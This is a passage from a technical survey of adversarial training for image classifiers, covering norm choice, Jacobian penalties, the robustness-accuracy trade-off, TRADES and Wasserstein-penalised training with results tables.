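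The adversary's norm also interacts with any explicit penalty on the weights. The large-feature and small-feature classifiers have the same ℓ2 norm, so the usual ℓ2 penalty is the same for both, while an ℓ∞ adversary separates them more as ε grows. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues derive exact limits for binary classification with many features, under several attacks and penalty norms. They find that when data are scarce, the choice of penalty norm matters more as perturbations get larger.

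### Deep networks: a penalty on the Jacobian

A deep network has no single weight vector, but its Jacobian plays a similar role near a given input. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the network's logits (its raw scores for the classes) with respect to the input. In a ReLU network, the pattern of active units divides the input space into cells, and inside a cell the network is exactly linear, so f(x + δ) = f(x) + Jδ. Suppose that the adversary maximises the ℓq distance between the clean and perturbed logits, and that its ℓp ball fits inside one cell. Then

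$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q = \varepsilon\,\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|Jv\|_q = \varepsilon\,\|J\|_{p,q}.$$

The operator norm $\|J\|_{p,q}$ is the most that J can amplify an input change, with the change measured in ℓp and the result in ℓq. For a network with a single output, it is the dual norm of the gradient, as in the linear case.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove that PGD training is then equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on this norm at each data point. Their theorem covers the search as well as its target, since PGD takes the same steps as a standard iterative method for computing the operator norm. It has these conditions:

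- The ball around each input lies inside one cell.
- The PGD step size tends to infinity, so each step lands on the boundary of the ball and its starting point no longer matters.
- The adversary maximises the distance between logits rather than cross-entropy, and training adds this distance to the clean loss.
- Both p and q are 1, 2 or ∞.

The quantity that the penalty controls depends on the norm. For an ℓ1 adversary, it is the largest column of J, corresponding to the colour value with the most influence on the outputs. For an ℓ2 adversary with q = 2, it is the largest singular value. For an ℓ∞ adversary with q = ∞, it is the largest row sum of absolute values, corresponding to the output with the greatest total sensitivity to all the inputs. For ℓ∞ with q = 1 or 2, computing the norm of J exactly is NP-hard, so neither PGD nor the penalty is guaranteed to find the true maximum.

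Ordinary adversarial training violates most of these conditions, so Roth and colleagues tested the theorem experimentally. They trained seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and cross-entropy, and others with the operator-norm penalty. They tuned the penalty to give about the same clean accuracy as PGD training: 84.6% against 83.6% for ℓ2, and 83.0% against 82.9% for ℓ∞. Training with neither method reached 93.5%. With clean accuracy matched, robust accuracy was also about equal for the two methods over a range of radii. A penalty on the norms of the separate weight matrices, which ignores the data, lowered clean accuracy to 81.5% and gave little robustness. The attacks used ten steps, but longer ones led to the same conclusions.

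The infinite step size seems harmless, because robustness rose with the step size and then levelled off. The single-cell condition is harder to accept. Roth and colleagues found that networks stay close to linear across the whole training ball after PGD training, but not after ordinary training. This supports the equivalence at the end of PGD training, but less so early on, when the network is not yet close to linear and a search can find perturbations that a penalty at the clean input would miss.

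### Replacing the search with a local penalty

The search would be unnecessary if training only had to control the network's behaviour inside one cell. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, test this on MNIST. At each hidden layer, they subtract the signal before the ReLU from the signal after it, then pass the difference through the remaining layers with the ReLUs removed. This gives one direction in logit space per layer without differentiating with respect to the input. Their penalty grows if shifting the logits along one of these directions would change the network's prediction. It takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps.

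The corresponding directions in input space capture much of what makes perturbations harmful. AutoAttack, with a radius of 10% of the image's ℓ2 norm, succeeded in 28.0% of attacks on an ordinary network. Removing each perturbation's component along seven of these directions, out of 784 dimensions, cut the success rate to 9.2%, compared with 25.4% when seven random directions were removed.

The trained networks had the following accuracies (in %) under AutoAttack. The ℓ2 radii are fractions of the image's ℓ2 norm, which averages about 9.2. The PGD networks used a fraction of 0.075 in training.

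| Attack | Ordinary training | Local penalty | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.010 | 99.17 | 99.27 | 99.19 | 99.20 |
| ℓ2, 0.020 | 98.63 | 98.97 | 98.96 | 99.02 |
| ℓ2, 0.075 | 88.40 | 94.94 | 96.15 | 96.64 |
| ℓ2, 0.150 | 17.54 | 60.33 | 72.53 | 76.03 |
| ℓ∞, 0.150 | 0.00 | 12.57 | 38.42 | 47.76 |

Johnson and Rim stress that their penalty matches PGD training at small radii, but at a radius of 0.020 the ordinary network already classifies 98.63% correctly, so no method can add much robustness. PGD training is ahead where attacks do more damage, by 15.7 points at the largest ℓ2 radius and 35.2 points at the largest ℓ∞ radius. Their explanation is that large perturbations leave the cell that the penalty describes, whereas PGD can follow the loss across cell boundaries. If so, PGD's search improves on the penalty where the condition in Roth and colleagues' theorem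 fails.

### A defence built for one norm

ℓ∞ training on MNIST has also produced a solution that is far from linear. When Mądry and colleagues looked inside their robust MNIST network, they found that only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer did anything useful, and that each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter just rescales the image. With the bias and the ReLU that follow, it computes ReLU(αx − β) for each pixel x, which is zero for every pixel darker than β/α.

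Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, a black pixel can rise to 0.3 at most, and a white one can fall no lower than 0.7, so a threshold at 0.5 still separates them under any allowed perturbation. An ℓ2 bound doesn't limit each pixel this tightly. With a radius of 2, an ℓ2 adversary can move four pixels by 1, or eleven pixels by 0.6, and either change crosses the threshold. This fits the poor result of a similarly trained network against the Boundary Attack at that ℓ2 radius.

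### Robustness against a norm not used in training

Some robustness carries over by geometry alone. A network that withstands every perturbation in one ball also withstands every smaller ball inside it, whatever the norm. For the CIFAR-10 radii used above, the largest balls of the other norms that fit inside are small:

| Robust to | Also robust to ℓ∞ up to | ℓ2 up to | ℓ1 up to |
|---|---|---|---|
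| ℓ∞, radius 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1, radius 12 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 12 |

None of the three full balls contains another, so robustness within one ball does not guarantee robustness at the radius researchers test in another norm. Any robustness beyond what the geometry guarantees depends on what the network has learned.

Training in one norm sometimes gives much more robustness in another than the training radius implies. Johnson and Rim trained networks with 40-step PGD at an absolute ℓ2 radius of about 0.69. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so robustness at this radius implies ℓ∞ robustness only up to 0.69/√784, or about 0.025. Yet at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, four times the implied radius, these networks still had 88.7% accuracy, compared with 25.0% for the ordinary network. The threshold filters show that transfer from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 can be much worse.

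Liang and colleagues report that networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks generally do poorly against ℓ2 attacks, and that ℓ1 attacks are strong against networks trained in any norm, including ℓ1. They suggest that a network becomes robust only to the patterns it has seen in training. In one test on ImageNet-100, they compared a network trained in ℓ2 with one trained using a perceptual distance, which compares images by their features inside a network. Both had a robust accuracy of 0% against ℓ1 perturbations of radius 1,200. The perturbations found with the ℓ2 and perceptual distances had similar ratios of ℓ1 to ℓ2 norm, which fits the explanation. But an ℓ1 perturbation of radius 1,200 can change 1,200 colour values from 0 to 1, so the attack might succeed because of its size rather than its pattern. A fairer test would be to train networks on perturbations of equal size but different patterns,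 then test each network on the patterns it wasn't trained on.

### Training against several norms at once

Training against all the norms of interest cannot always make a network robust to all of them, because at some radii no classifier can withstand attacks in two norms together. In the example with one feature of 1 and 100 features of 0.1, suppose the other class is the mirror image, with one feature of −1 and 100 of −0.1. An ℓ∞ adversary with a radius of 0.2 can flip the small features of the positive example, which gives (1, −0.1, …, −0.1). An ℓ1 adversary with a radius of 2 can flip the large feature of the negative example, which gives the same input. Since the two have different labels, every classifier gets one of them wrong.

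A classifier can withstand either attack alone if it relies on the right features. The large-feature classifier keeps a margin of 0.8 under the ℓ∞ attack, and the small-feature classifier keeps 0.8 under the ℓ1 attack. Whether the two norms conflict depends on the radii, and at half these radii one classifier can withstand both attacks. A classifier with a weight of 1 on the large feature and 0.1 on each small one has a clean margin of 2, which falls to 0.9 under ℓ∞ with radius 0.1 and to 1 under ℓ1 with radius 1.

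Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove a trade-off of this kind for noisy features in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They also trained deep networks against several attacks, using either the worst perturbation found for each image or all of them. For the ℓ1 case, they designed an attack that changes a small percentage of the coordinates at each step. None of these networks was as robust to each attack as a network trained on that attack alone. On MNIST, training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 together reached only about 50% robust accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh attribute this to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless to the adversary although the network is not robust. The threshold filters have the same effect. In the same year, *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* used a new attack to show that leading adversarially trained networks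 were not robust to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations at once.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* merges the attacks into one search. At each iteration, the adversary computes the steepest step for each norm, projects each result onto that norm's ball, and continues from whichever has the highest loss. All the candidates use the same gradient, so each iteration needs a few extra forward passes. On CIFAR-10, at the same radii as above, the trained network classified 47.0% of test images correctly under every attack in all three balls, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods. The ℓ1 part of these figures is the most doubtful, because ℓ1 PGD gave such a poor estimate of the robustness of the network trained against it.

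## Choosing the radius: what robustness costs in clean accuracy

Adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 8 levels out of 255 lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network by 7.9 percentage points and raised its robust accuracy by 42.3 points. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that clean accuracy falls further as the training radius grows, even when the training batches also contain unaltered images.

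### What a larger radius does to training

An ℓ2 adversary of radius ε against a linear classifier moves every correctly classified input closer to the decision boundary by ε, or across it. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) describe this in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* as a translation of the data. A small shift trains the classifier to have a wider margin, but a shift larger than most inputs' distances to the boundary puts most of the training set on the wrong side and makes training unstable. Galloway and colleagues conclude that ε should differ from example to example, as it does in some methods based on minimum-norm search.

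The test used logistic regression on MNIST threes and sevens, where FGSM finds the exact worst-case ℓ∞ perturbation. The earlier baseline, trained without an adversary, had 98.4% clean accuracy and 1% robust accuracy at ε = 0.25. Training against FGSM at that radius gave about 96% clean and 71% robust accuracy. Training failed at ε = 0.5, which is unsurprising because a perturbation that large can turn every image into the same grey square.

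Deep networks with too little capacity can fail at smaller radii. The small MNIST networks that gave every image the same label did so at ε = 0.3. A constant answer may be the best solution to the min-max problem that a small network can represent. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, about 2.3, whatever the adversary does. If an adversary can push a more accurate network down to 1% confidence in the correct class, that network's loss is 4.6. As Mądry and colleagues increased the capacity, the worst-case loss fell. Their explanation is that a simple boundary may separate the images without separating the balls around them.

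The training radius also affects robustness to larger perturbations. On MNIST, robust accuracy held up at every radius up to the training radius of 0.3 and dropped sharply soon after, possibly because of the network's threshold filters. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 works equally well against the training adversary, so the objective doesn't favour a threshold near the middle. With a threshold of 0.35, an adversary of radius 0.36 can push every black pixel above it. Accuracy fell more gradually in the MNIST networks that Johnson and Rim trained with 40-step ℓ2 PGD, which still had 76.0% accuracy at twice their training radius.

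### A distribution where the cost is unavoidable

Researchers disagree about whether a robust network has to lose clean accuracy at all. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a case in which it does. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\mu y,\,1).$$

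With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and μ = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 2μ = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from μy to −μy, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The adversary can't flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

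No classifier escapes this choice. If its clean error is e, its robust accuracy at ε ≥ 2μ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e.$$

The bound holds because attacked inputs of one class look like clean inputs of the other. Take a typical input of class 1, whose strong feature is 1. After the attack, its weak features centre on −μ, so it looks like a clean input of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that labels these rare clean inputs correctly must therefore get the attacked typical ones wrong. The rare inputs make up a share 1 − p of the data, so the classifier's error on them is at most e/(1 − p), and it can be right on at most that share of the attacked typical inputs. Typical inputs make up a share p of the data, which gives the bound. Attacked rare inputs don't raise it, because the classifier could get them right only by mislabelling typical clean inputs, and each such error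 would gain less robust accuracy.

At p = 0.95 the bound on robust accuracy is 19e, so a clean accuracy of 99% allows a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% allows at most 76%. More training data can't raise this limit, because it comes from the data distribution.

### Whether photographs resemble it

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that classes in real image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class, using datasets that included SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes).

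| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

These figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. On CIFAR-10, an adversary would need a radius of at least 0.106, half the smallest distance between images of different classes, to make two such images identical. That is more than three times the usual radius.

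Yang and colleagues then prove that if all possible inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at radius r. The classifier assigns each input to the class with the closest possible member. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. After a perturbation smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the prediction doesn't change. But applying this rule requires knowing every possible input from each class. With only a finite training set, the rule becomes nearest-neighbour classification, and the guarantee no longer covers new images.

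The distances in the table don't refute Tsipras and colleagues either, because a sample from their distribution would pass the same test. In a sample the size of CIFAR-10, any two inputs would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, while a radius of 0.06 can close a gap of only 0.12. The attack still succeeds because it only has to produce an input that would be plausible for the other class, which needn't match any input in the sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on samples can't guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, but they expect close pairs to be too rare to matter on test sets.

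Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that researchers choose perturbations that people can't notice, so a person is already an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use brittle patterns that people ignore. If so, a network trained to ignore those patterns would lose the accuracy that came from them. Nobody has settled the dispute by measuring how much of a network's clean accuracy on photographs depends on such patterns.

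### How limited data raises the cost

Raghunathan and colleagues propose an explanation that doesn't require robustness and accuracy to conflict in the data distribution. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew, and they suggest that it would disappear with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues had seen nearly the reverse, with adversarial training improving clean accuracy on small training sets and reducing it on larger ones. The improvement was clearest on MNIST and weaker on CIFAR-10, so the choice of dataset may explain part of the difference between the two findings. The gap could also open at small sample sizes and close again at much larger ones.

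Extra training inputs can make a model worse even when their labels are correct. Raghunathan and colleagues explain this with linear regression on three features. Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). That input determines only the third coefficient. Training picks the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, which is (0, 0, 1). Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output of 1. The first two coefficients must add up to 1, so the smallest-norm fit becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first coefficient is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong. If the first feature has a variance of 1 in the test data and the second a variance of 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. Adding one more input, (1, −1, 0), would determine both coefficients and remove the error.

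Deep networks show the pattern this explanation predicts. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially at radius 0.031 and attacked it with ten-step PGD. It withstood the attack on about 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images. The network had enough capacity to fit the attacked training images, so its failures on the test images must come from poor generalisation. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to generalisation, and stresses the amount of training data.

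### A conflict that shrinks but does not vanish

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies inputs whose labels are partly random. At each input x, class 1 has probability m(x), and the best clean classifier answers 1 wherever m(x) exceeds 1/2. Suppose m crosses 1/2 within a short stretch of width h and changes at a bounded rate. A classifier that ignores the crossing makes more clean errors, which adds roughly h² to its error. A classifier that follows the crossing must switch its answer somewhere, and an ℓ2 adversary of radius r can change the answer for every input within r of the switch, which adds roughly r to its error under attack. Ignoring the crossing therefore adds less error when h is below about √r. As the radius grows, it becomes worthwhile to smooth away more detail, which lowers clean accuracy.

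Their theorem expresses this as convergence rates. Let s measure the smoothness of m in its least smooth direction, and let a be an exponent that is larger when fewer inputs have nearly even odds. If s ≤ 1 and a·s < 1, there is a range of radii that shrink as the sample size n grows, but not too quickly, for which no classifier attains both the best clean rate and the best robust rate. In one dimension with s = 1, a = 1/2 and r = 1/√n, the best robust excess error shrinks like n^(−3/8), but only like n^(−1/3) for classifiers that also attain the best clean rate.

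The ratio between the two is n^(1/24), or about 1.8 for a million examples, ignoring constants. So the conflict is mild in this example, and both errors still go to zero. The theorem concerns the worst case over a family of distributions in which inputs occur everywhere, including at the boundary. It doesn't apply if the classes are separated by a gap, as Yang and colleagues suppose. For CIFAR-10, the 50-point difference between training and test robustness looks like a more pressing problem than either theoretical limit.

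### Ways to lower the cost

**TRADES.** An input counts towards the robust error either because the network already gets it wrong, or because the network gets it right and some allowed perturbation changes the answer. TRADES, a method from 2019, gives each case its own term:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(p_\theta(x),\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

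Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ. The adversary ignores the label and looks for the largest change in the output. The weight β sets how heavily the loss penalizes that change, so it also controls the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy at a fixed radius.

On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that TRADES had higher clean and robust accuracy than standard adversarial training when the weight β was 1, 3 or 6. Raising β from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points and raised robust accuracy by 2.0. On Restricted ImageNet, the same change lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and did not improve robustness, so β has to be chosen using a validation set.

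A network's capacity affects how much weight training can put on robustness before accuracy falls. On MNIST at radius 0.1, Yang and colleagues raised that weight, β, from 1 to 6 in two networks. In the smaller one, clean accuracy fell from 99.26% to 97.54% and robust accuracy fell too, from 96.60% to 93.68%. In the larger one, clean accuracy stayed at 99.6% and robust accuracy rose from 98.10% to 98.73%.

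Robust self-training uses unlabelled images. A standard network labels them, and a second network then trains adversarially on both these and the originally labelled images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) explains that this can work because a standard network may need only a few labels to become accurate, and the labels it predicts can then help train the robust one. Images from a generative model could serve the same purpose if the standard network labels them reliably.

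Raghunathan and colleagues prove that self-training removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over standard adversarial training at every training-set size they tried, with the largest gains at small sizes. The unlabelled images seem essential. Yang and colleagues' version, which used only labelled data, raised clean accuracy from 83.5% to as much as 85.1% but lowered robust accuracy from 43.5% to 39.6%.

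Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a less demanding way to improve generalisation. With TRADES at β = 6, it added 3.7 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. With standard adversarial training, it added 1.7 points of clean accuracy but slightly reduced robustness.

**Mixing two classifiers.** Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, take a weighted average of the output probabilities of an ordinary network and a robust one. This works because the robust network tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose there are two classes and the robust network has a weight of 0.6. On an attacked image, the robust network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the ordinary one gives it 0, so the mixture gives it 0.54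 and classifies the image correctly. On a clean image, the robust network is narrowly wrong, giving the correct class 0.45, but the ordinary one gives it 0.99, so the mixture gives it 0.67 and is also correct. A third network adjusts the weights according to whether the input looks attacked. At the time of submission, the system's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, was ten points above that of every model on the RobustBench leaderboard. However, the system needs more than one network for each prediction.

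**Tangent-space training.** Natural images occupy a small, curved surface in pixel space, and a perturbation can move an image along that surface or away from it. Yi, Lai and Li (2026), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, argue that training on perturbations that point away from the surface distorts the decision boundary and lowers clean accuracy. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate the directions along the surface at each training image. In each batch, they attack every image, keep the half of the perturbations with the largest components along the surface, and train on the other images unaltered. Training takes 1.24 times as long as standard adversarial training.

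On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 1.9 points and robust accuracy by 0.7. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 49.9% to 53.2%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 25.3% to 25.1%. Some of the gain might come from leaving half of each batch unaltered. But when Yi and colleagues tried the opposite rule on synthetic data, keeping the perturbations with the smallest component along the surface, clean and robust accuracy were lower in every setting. Their theoretical bound is less persuasive, because it is uninformative once the total variation distance between clean and altered data passes 1/4. It limits the difference between clean and adversarial risk to four times that distance, and the difference can't exceed 1 in any case.

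The table gives the accuracies in %, all for ℓ∞ perturbations.

| Source | Dataset and radius | Training | Clean | Robust | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Ordinary | 93.81 | 0.00 | 10-step PGD |
| | | Standard adversarial | 83.51 | 43.51 | |
| | | TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55 | 46.63 | |
| | | TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 | 48.58 | |
| | | TRADES, β = 6, dropout | 84.69 | 52.32 | |
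| Yang and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, 0.005 | Ordinary | 93.47 | 7.89 | 10-step PGD |
| | | Standard adversarial | 90.33 | 82.25 | |
| | | TRADES, β = 3 | 90.75 | 82.28 | |
| Yi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 90.72 | 0.0 | AutoAttack |
| | | Standard adversarial | 81.53 | 35.89 | |
| | | Tangent-space | 83.47 | 36.58 | |
| Bai and colleagues | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Mixed classifiers | 85.21 | 38.72 | AutoAttack |

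Only rows from the same source and dataset allow a fair comparison, because the networks and attacks differ between sources. The rows also don't show the best results achieved, since Yang and colleagues didn't aim for the best performance, and Yi and colleagues trained without data augmentation because their method stores a surface estimate for each exact image.

### A procedure for setting the radius

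1. **Find the ceiling.** Measure the distances between images of different classes in the chosen norm, set aside duplicates and labelling errors, and halve the smallest distance. A larger radius makes some errors unavoidable. Then look at perturbed images, because the true label may become unclear much sooner. Mądry and colleagues noted that ℓ2 perturbations of size 4.5 on MNIST could confuse even people.
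2. **Fix the test radius.** Take it from the threat model, below the ceiling, and keep it the same for every network.
3. **Train at several radii.** Include a network with no adversary, a few with smaller radii, and one with a radius slightly above the test radius, in case robustness drops sharply just past the training value.
4. **Diagnose failures before changing the radius.** If the network gives every image the same label, try a larger network. If it is robust on training images but not on new ones, try more data, dropout or TRADES.
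5. **Choose on held-out images, both clean and attacked.** In a simulation with 400 examples, Zhang and colleagues found that selecting a classifier by its error under attack greatly reduced the share of inputs an adversary could flip, and raised clean error only modestly.
6. **Test beyond the chosen radius.** Galloway and colleagues recommend increasing the perturbation until accuracy falls below chance, since the shape of the decline shows weaknesses that a single radius can hide.

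The choice in step 5 depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. Let q be the share of inputs that are attacked, and let an error caused by an attack be c times as harmful as an ordinary one. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training is worthwhile if 42.3 × qc exceeds 7.9 × (1 − q). If all errors are equally harmful, this requires attacks on about 16% of inputs. If errors caused by attacks are 100 times as harmful, about 0.2% is enough.

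## Replacing the ball with a penalty on distance

Galloway and colleagues advise varying ε from example to example, which is hard with a norm ball because someone has to choose every radius. With a penalty on distance, how far each input moves is set automatically. The adversary may move an input any distance, but distance lowers its objective, so it does best to stop where moving further would add more penalty than loss. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) built a training method on this idea in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. For smooth networks and small perturbations, they proved that training converges and derived a computable upper bound on the worst-case loss.

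### How far the adversary moves an input

For an input x with label y, the penalised adversary solves

$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta,x,y)=\max_{x'}\big\{L(\theta,x',y)-\gamma\,c(x',x)\big\},$$

where c(x′, x) is the cost of moving x to x′ and γ is the price of one unit of cost. Sinha and colleagues mostly use the squared Euclidean distance as the cost. The worked examples below use half of it, which keeps the formulas simple, so a γ of 2 in the examples corresponds to a γ of 1 in the experiments.

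Suppose that moving a single coordinate by δ raises the loss by gδ + (κ/2)δ², where g is the slope at the clean input and κ is the curvature. After subtracting the penalty (γ/2)δ², the slope of the objective is g − (γ − κ)δ. If γ is larger than κ, the maximum is at

$$\delta^{*}=\frac{g}{\gamma-\kappa}.$$

With g = 1 and κ = 2, the best perturbation is 1 at γ = 3 and 10 at γ = 2.1. At γ = 2 or less, the objective has no maximum because it keeps rising as the perturbation grows, and on an image only the pixel range would limit the perturbation.

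Near that threshold, a search with few steps can stop far short of the maximum. Starting from zero, 15 gradient steps of size 1/3 reach 0.998 at γ = 3, where the maximum is 1. At γ = 2.1 they reach about 4, where the maximum is 10. At γ = 2 they reach 5, and another 15 steps would reach 10. Once γ is close to the curvature or below it, the number of steps limits the perturbation more than the penalty does. In a real network the curvature differs between inputs and changes during training, so the same γ can tightly limit the perturbation for one image and barely limit it for another.

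### An average budget in place of one per example

If two inputs have linear losses with gradients 1 and 3, the penalised adversary at γ = 2 moves them by g/γ, which is 0.5 and 1.5. The mean square of these perturbations is 1.25. A ball that allows the same mean square has a radius of √1.25, so an adversary limited to it moves both inputs by about 1.12. The average loss rises by 2.5 under the penalty and by 2.24 in the ball. The penalised adversary raises the loss more for the same mean square perturbation because it moves inputs further where the loss is steeper.

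Sinha and colleagues describe this budget with a Wasserstein distance. Think of the dataset as a distribution, with some probability resting on each example. The Wasserstein distance W(P, P₀) is the lowest average cost of moving the probability in P₀ until it matches P. Changing a label has infinite cost, so only the inputs can move. If the loss and the cost are continuous, then for any budget ρ > 0,

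$$\sup_{W(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_{P}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb E_{P_0}\big[\varphi_\gamma(\theta,x,y)\big]\Big\}.$$

The left side is the worst average loss an adversary can cause by moving the data at an average transport cost of at most ρ. The distributions within that cost form a Wasserstein ball around the data distribution. The right side has the same value but uses only the penalised adversary, which handles one example at a time.

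The formula holds for the two linear losses. Their perturbations have an average cost of 0.625, half the mean square. The penalised objective is g²/(2γ) for each input, which averages 2.5/γ. The right side is therefore 0.625γ + 2.5/γ. Its minimum is 2.5, at γ = 2, which matches the rise in loss found above.

The ball in PGD limits the distance for each example separately, whereas the Wasserstein ball limits the average transport cost, so an adversary can move one image less and another further. Training with a fixed γ does not fix this average. Sinha and colleagues choose γ in advance and accept whatever average results, so it can drift as the scale of the loss changes. Based on the duality formula, one could keep the average near a target by raising γ when the average over recent batches is too high and lowering it when the average is too low.

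The choice of loss affects how an average budget is divided among images. Cross-entropy is nearly flat when the network is confident and right, and steep when it is wrong, so the budget tends to go to images the network already misclassifies or nearly misclassifies. This raises the loss but may change few predictions.

### The training algorithm and its convergence condition

Training follows the same loop as PGD training, but the inner search starts from the clean input and does not project onto a ball. It takes gradient steps to increase the loss minus γ times the cost, stopping near a maximum. Training this way takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as with PGD.

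The guarantee comes from extending the calculation with g and κ to many dimensions. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input never changes by more than κ per unit of distance. If γ exceeds κ, the penalised objective curves downwards in every direction, a property called strong concavity. It then has exactly one maximum, and gradient ascent with a suitable step size shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor at each step. PGD on a deep network has no such guarantee because the loss it searches has many local maxima. A single maximum also satisfies the condition in Danskin's theorem, which rules out the ties that can make a training step raise the worst-case loss.

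Under similar smoothness conditions on the parameters, Sinha and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the training objective falls in proportion to 1/√T over T updates, the same rate as in ordinary training of a non-convex network. As in ordinary training, the theorem guarantees only a point where the gradient is small, which may not be the best network. If each inner search stops short of the maximum by ε, the bound contains an extra term proportional to ε/(γ − κ). More training does not remove this term, and it grows without limit as γ approaches κ.

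The theorem does not cover ReLU networks because their gradient jumps at each kink, so no finite κ exists. Sinha and colleagues also show that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network inside a box can be NP-hard. They recommend smooth activations such as the ELU, which replaces the ReLU's flat part with an exponential curve. For an ELU network, comparing the second derivatives of the loss at each training example with γ gives only an approximate check, because the condition must hold at every point the search might reach.

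A small experiment used points in a plane, labelled by their distance from the origin, so the ideal boundary was a circle. Ordinary training and training against a one-step adversary both produced lopsided boundaries. Training against the penalised adversary produced a symmetric boundary with ELU units but an uneven one with ReLU units.

### What the certificate guarantees

The duality formula also gives an upper bound on the damage an adversary can do. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t) over the draw of n training examples, the following holds for every ρ and γ at once:

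$$\sup_{W(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[L]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi_\gamma(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\epsilon_n(t).$$

The first two terms come from the duality formula, and the third accounts for the difference between the training sample and the true distribution. Any γ gives a valid bound, but some of these bounds are loose. For the two linear losses with ρ = 0.625, γ = 4 gives a bound of 3.125, but the true worst case is 2.5. The bound is tightest when ρ equals the average cost of the perturbations that the adversary finds at that γ. The first two terms then add up to the average loss on the perturbed training examples, which training already computes.

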